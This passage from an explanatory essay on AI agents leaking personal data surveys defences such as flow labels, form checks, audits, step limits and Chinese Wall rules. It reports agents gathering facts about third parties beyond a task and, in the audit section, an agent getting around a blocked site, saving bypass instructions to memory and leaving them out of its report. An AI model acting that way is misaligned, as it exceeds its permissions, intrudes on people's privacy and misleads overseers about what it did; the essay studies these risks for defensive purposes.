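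Half of the 36 leaks that remained with another model, DeepSeek-R1, came from wrong judgements. In 11 more, the model judged correctly but sent the information anyway. The protection also weakened in more complicated work. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* reports that, in live tests of OpenAI's o3, PrivacyChecker cut the leak rate from 24.3% to 6.7% with two tools, but only from 28.6% to 16.7% with three.

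These tests measured what agents finally sent. Developers can also attach PrivacyChecker to a particular tool, and a version attached to web search could protect Judith better. For instance, blocking the query about her allergies would have kept the assistant from finding the fundraising page.

Training can build similar judgement into the model. Microsoft's researchers rewarded models for completing tasks using only appropriate information and penalised them for inappropriate disclosures. Each cell in the table gives the leak rate, followed by the helpfulness score out of 3.

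| Model | Before | Told to reason about norms first | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 47.9% / 1.78 | 28.8% / 1.17 | 31.1% / 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.3% / 1.99 | 44.8% / 2.13 | 33.7% / 2.08 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.9% / 2.37 | 42.8% / 2.27 | 33.9% / 2.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.2% / 1.05 | 21.3% / 1.29 | 18.5% / 1.18 |

Training cut leaks by about a third in three of the models without much loss of helpfulness, but did not reduce them in Llama. These are small models, and even the best of the three leaked in nearly a third of cases. The reward also doesn't depend on what a model reads. To discourage incidental profiles, developers would also have to penalise unnecessary searches about people, which means scoring the whole trace instead of the final message.

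### Following information to its destination

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and has ordinary software, not the language model, enforce rules about where labelled data may go. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, built a system of this kind called FlowSeal. It labels each sensitive record with its owner, tracks which records the agent has read, and intercepts every attempt to write or share something. If ℓ(c) is the label of the content and ℓ(d) the label of the destination, the software allows the message only if

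ℓ(c) ⊑ ℓ(d) or declassify(c, d) = SAFE

The first condition holds when the destination may receive data with that label. To check the second, a separate language model compares the message with the protected records and outputs only "SAFE" or "BLOCKED". This model isn't given the agent's conversation, so it is harder for an outsider to manipulate.

A summary inherits the labels of every record it draws on, so the owner of each record must agree before the agent shares the summary. This is close to Nissenbaum's notion of "origin", because the assistant's note about Judith would stay linked to the newsletter and the fundraising page.

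FlowSeal kept leaks between 0% and 3.3% across eight kinds of attempt to extract secrets. It completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of five other defences, and runs took 37% longer than with no defence. Its larger drawback was that it often withheld records it should have shared. In tests where the data subject was willing to consent, it passed on only 32.7% of them, while four other defences passed on between 61% and 86%. The agent asked for consent less often under FlowSeal.

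FlowSeal tracks what an agent reads but doesn't stop the agent from reading it. Its labels come from sources such as email senders and document permissions, which identify owners reasonably well inside a company. On the web, these labels would often name the wrong person. For example, the newsletter belongs to its editors, but the sentence about the lunches concerns Judith. Shim and colleagues also acknowledge that someone could split a protected fact across several messages that each look harmless, which is the aggregation problem again.

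### Stopping or asking when a source fails

Many of the searches in *Agent Meltdowns* began with a missing page or file, so one remedy is to limit how long an agent can keep looking. Jha and colleagues calculated what would have happened if software had stopped every run after a fixed number of steps.

| Steps allowed | Meltdowns prevented | Successful error-free runs cut short |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 69.8% | 49.8% |
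| 5 | 50.1% | 35.5% |
| 10 | 20.0% | 10.6% |
| 20 | 5.3% | 4.4% |

If most tasks run without errors, a step limit can cut short many more useful runs than the meltdowns it prevents. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tasks hit an error, 65% of those lead to a meltdown, and the other 950 would succeed. A five-step limit would prevent about 16 meltdowns and cut short about 337 useful runs. Adjusting the limit to each task might work better, but developers would have to know how many steps each task should take.

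A failed source is a better reason for an agent to stop than having taken five steps. An agent could retry a missing page once and then report the problem. In the run that led to the website owner's résumé, the agent suggested in its final report that the user upload the dataset or supply a working link. It could have done so after the first few refusals, before it had read anything about the owner. Jha and colleagues recommend training agents to stop gracefully when they can't complete a task.

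If Owen's mail doesn't show what Judith eats, his assistant could likewise offer to write and ask her. This limits how much it collects about her but adds some delay.

### Checking before anything is sent

*GapLeak* proposes a check when an agent submits a form. A separate model, GPT-5.5, compares each field with the materials the user supplied and clears any optional field whose content doesn't come from them. In tests with three models, this cut the disclosure score from 32.4% to 1.2% for the user's own data and from 43.9% to 1.4% for other people's data.

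Task success stayed at 65%, but it could hardly have changed, because it depended on the required fields, which the check exempts. The exemption also caused leaks. For example, GPT 5.4 put an employer's name in a required field about professional experience, and the check let it through.

The check might remove the wrong information in the case of Judith's dinner. Owen never supplied her dietary needs, so if the restaurant's form had an optional box for them, the check would empty it. The restaurant wouldn't learn that she can't eat gluten, but the assistant would still hold her religion, her illness and her partner's name. The check would work better if it also accepted facts that people had provided about themselves for the task.

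Many companies rely on users to approve what agents send. OpenAI's Operator, an early browser agent, asked for confirmation before significant actions. Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, give reason to doubt that user approval protects privacy. They asked 300 Americans to write a message, such as a reply to a friend about a job, and then compare it with an agent's version. Every agent version contained details that broke privacy norms. The reply about the job, for example, mentioned another candidate's traumatic experience. The survey didn't mention privacy until the participants had chosen.

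The rate of harmful disclosure in the participants' own drafts was 15.7%, based on their later ratings of harm. It would have been 38.4% if everyone who preferred the agent's version had sent it, and 55.0% if those who liked both versions equally had sent the agent's too. Many participants chose for reasons such as tone and didn't notice the leak. People might be more careful when a live agent is about to write to their employer than when comparing drafts in a survey. But the participants had their own, usually safer, version to compare with the agent's, which a user approving an agent's work normally doesn't have.

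Even a careful user who checks the final form before approving it is too late to prevent a profile. *GapLeak* points out that the sensitive facts are already in the agent's working context by then. It would be better for the agent to ask for approval before it opens a new kind of source. For example, it could ask Owen whether to search the web for Judith or write to her. Users can tolerate one such question per task, but not a warning about every page.

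### Audits, separate memories and deletion

An audit can find what earlier checks missed. *AudAgent* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) describes a system that compares an agent's behaviour with a company's privacy policy. Several language models translate the policy into rules about what data the agent may collect, under what conditions, for what purpose, who it may share them with and how long it may keep them. The models settle differences by vote. A program on the user's computer then looks for sensitive data passing between the user, the agent and its tools. It displays possible violations as they happen and can block them. Zheng and colleagues found that agents running on Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models didn't refuse to process social security numbers through outside tools, so AudAgent blocked those operations.

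An audit of this kind can only be as strict as the policy it checks against. If a company's policy allowed its agents to use public information about colleagues, the newsletter would pass. Auditing software also finds social security numbers more easily than hints about someone's religion.

Auditors should check changes to an agent's persistent memory as well as its messages. When Claude Code got around the blocked site in Jha and colleagues' pilot, it also saved instructions for doing so in its project memory. In its final answer, it mentioned the bypass but not the saved instructions. An agent could also save a file on Judith without mentioning it.

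Keeping separate memories for separate tasks stops facts from combining but makes the agent somewhat less useful, as Yang and colleagues found. Neither separate memories nor deletion limits what the agent collects within a task, but deletion can shorten how long the agent keeps it. Software could clear a web page from the working context once the assistant has extracted the answer, and delete notes after their last foreseeable use. Both steps require deletion that really works, which Jarin and colleagues found lacking in the assistants they tested.

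Deleting the trace would also destroy evidence. A company could compromise by keeping the sequence of tools, times and websites while deleting the returned text and masking names in the queries. The trace would still show that an agent had opened a congregation's newsletter while booking a dinner, but not exactly what the agent had learned, which might matter if Judith complained.

### Rules that remember earlier reads

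The measures so far mostly apply to one source or message at a time, so they can miss a profile built from individually acceptable pieces. Database designers address this with rules that restrict what a user can read based on what they have already read. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) describes the best-known example, intended to keep financial analysts from advising a company while knowing its competitor's secrets.

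The Chinese Wall model groups files by company, and groups competing companies into conflict classes. Suppose an analyst can initially read any file on a bank and two oil companies, A and B. Once the analyst reads a file on A, the software refuses any file on B but still allows files on A and the bank. If the analyst had started with B, the software would have refused A. The University of Texas lecture *The Chinese Wall Policy* describes accesses as "sensitive to the history of past accesses".

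Brewer and Nash also restrict writing, because the analyst could otherwise copy A's secrets into the bank's file, where a colleague who advises B might read them. The software lets analysts write to one company's files only if they can't read confidential files about another. *Brewer-Nash Scrutinised* (2024) points out that this removes write permission rather implicitly. Information disguised so that it no longer identifies a company can move freely.

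Under this rule, a firm with five competing car makers as clients needs at least five analysts. The rule also fails if the software tracks programs instead of people, because an analyst could then open one client's files with one program and a competitor's with another. Brewer and Nash thought that fixed security labels couldn't express both the analyst's free first choice and the restrictions that follow from it. In *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls* (1992), Sandhu argued that a system of labels could enforce the rule, which suggests that developers could combine it with information-flow control.

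As an illustration, a similar rule for Owen's assistant could keep a running record for each person it reads about. Let C_p be the set of social contexts from which it has already read facts about person *p*, and let *k* be the number it may use without asking. The assistant may open a source *s* only if

context(s) ∈ C_p or |C_p| < k

Otherwise it has to ask. After it opens a source, the software adds that source's context to C_p. For Judith, the rule would work like this:

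| Source | Context | If k = 1 | If k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owen's mail | Work | Opens it | Opens it |
| Newsletter | Church | Asks | Opens it |
| Fundraising page | Charity | Asks | Asks |
| Local paper | Neighbourhood | Asks | Asks |

With a limit of one, the assistant would ask about Judith's diet before learning anything from outside work. With a limit of two, it would learn her religion and stop before reading the page about her illness. If it then booked a vegetarian restaurant without asking, Judith might get a meal that made her ill. The looser limit would therefore intrude on her without making the dinner safe, so the rule must require the assistant to ask when it reaches the limit, rather than silently stop. If the search results had been in a different order, the assistant would have learned about her illness instead of her religion, just as the analyst's first choice determines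 which oil company is off limits.

The writing rule also has a useful counterpart. Once the assistant had read about Judith in two contexts, the software could let it save only her requirements, such as "no meat, no gluten", without the reasons for them. That version could move freely, like the disguised company data.

The assistant would have to recognise a page's context from the search result, and that result may already reveal something. It would also have to know when two pages concern the same person. Several agents working for Owen would need to share one record, or they could get around the limit as the analyst does with two programs.

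### When the record is itself a profile

To apply this rule, the software has to store something like "Judith: work, church, charity", which is itself a small profile. The company would owe her the same legal duties for it as for other personal data. Brewer and Nash also concluded that the computer must keep a record of who has accessed what, but their record listed what analysts had read and did not reveal any company's secrets. A record organised by data subject can be revealing in itself, because an entry such as "fertility clinic" discloses something sensitive even to someone who never sees the page.

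Storing only a count would reveal less, but the software couldn't tell from "Judith: 3" whether the next page comes from a new context or one it has already counted. It could instead store a code for each context, computed with a secret key that it destroys when the task ends. The software could then recognise a repeated context during the task, but once the key was destroyed, nobody could test whether a code stood for a church. The same method could conceal Judith's name. With codes, the rule would still treat all contexts alike, so it couldn't be stricter about a clinic than about a running club.

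For the original dinner, it is better to erase the record when the task ends. The assistant's context already holds the pages while it works, so a list of their sources adds very little. If the software then erases both the pages and the list, and keeps no copy in the trace, the record has protected Judith with almost no loss of privacy.

This doesn't help with the notes about soft cheese, flights and a long absence, because they came from tasks in three different months, and a record erased in March would be gone by May. Even a permanent record of contexts would miss the problem, because all three notes came from work. To catch it, software would have to keep the notes' contents and check whether they suggested a pregnancy, which is the inference Judith would most want to prevent. Running that check on every colleague a user mentions would be worse than the occasional profile it caught.

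It would be better for the software to delete each note once its task is over. The note about soft cheese has no use after the March dinner, and the one about flying has none after the April booking. The assistant would then never hold all three notes at once, so nobody would need a detector. Owen's assistant would have to ask Judith again what she can eat when she next visits, but her answer might have changed by then.
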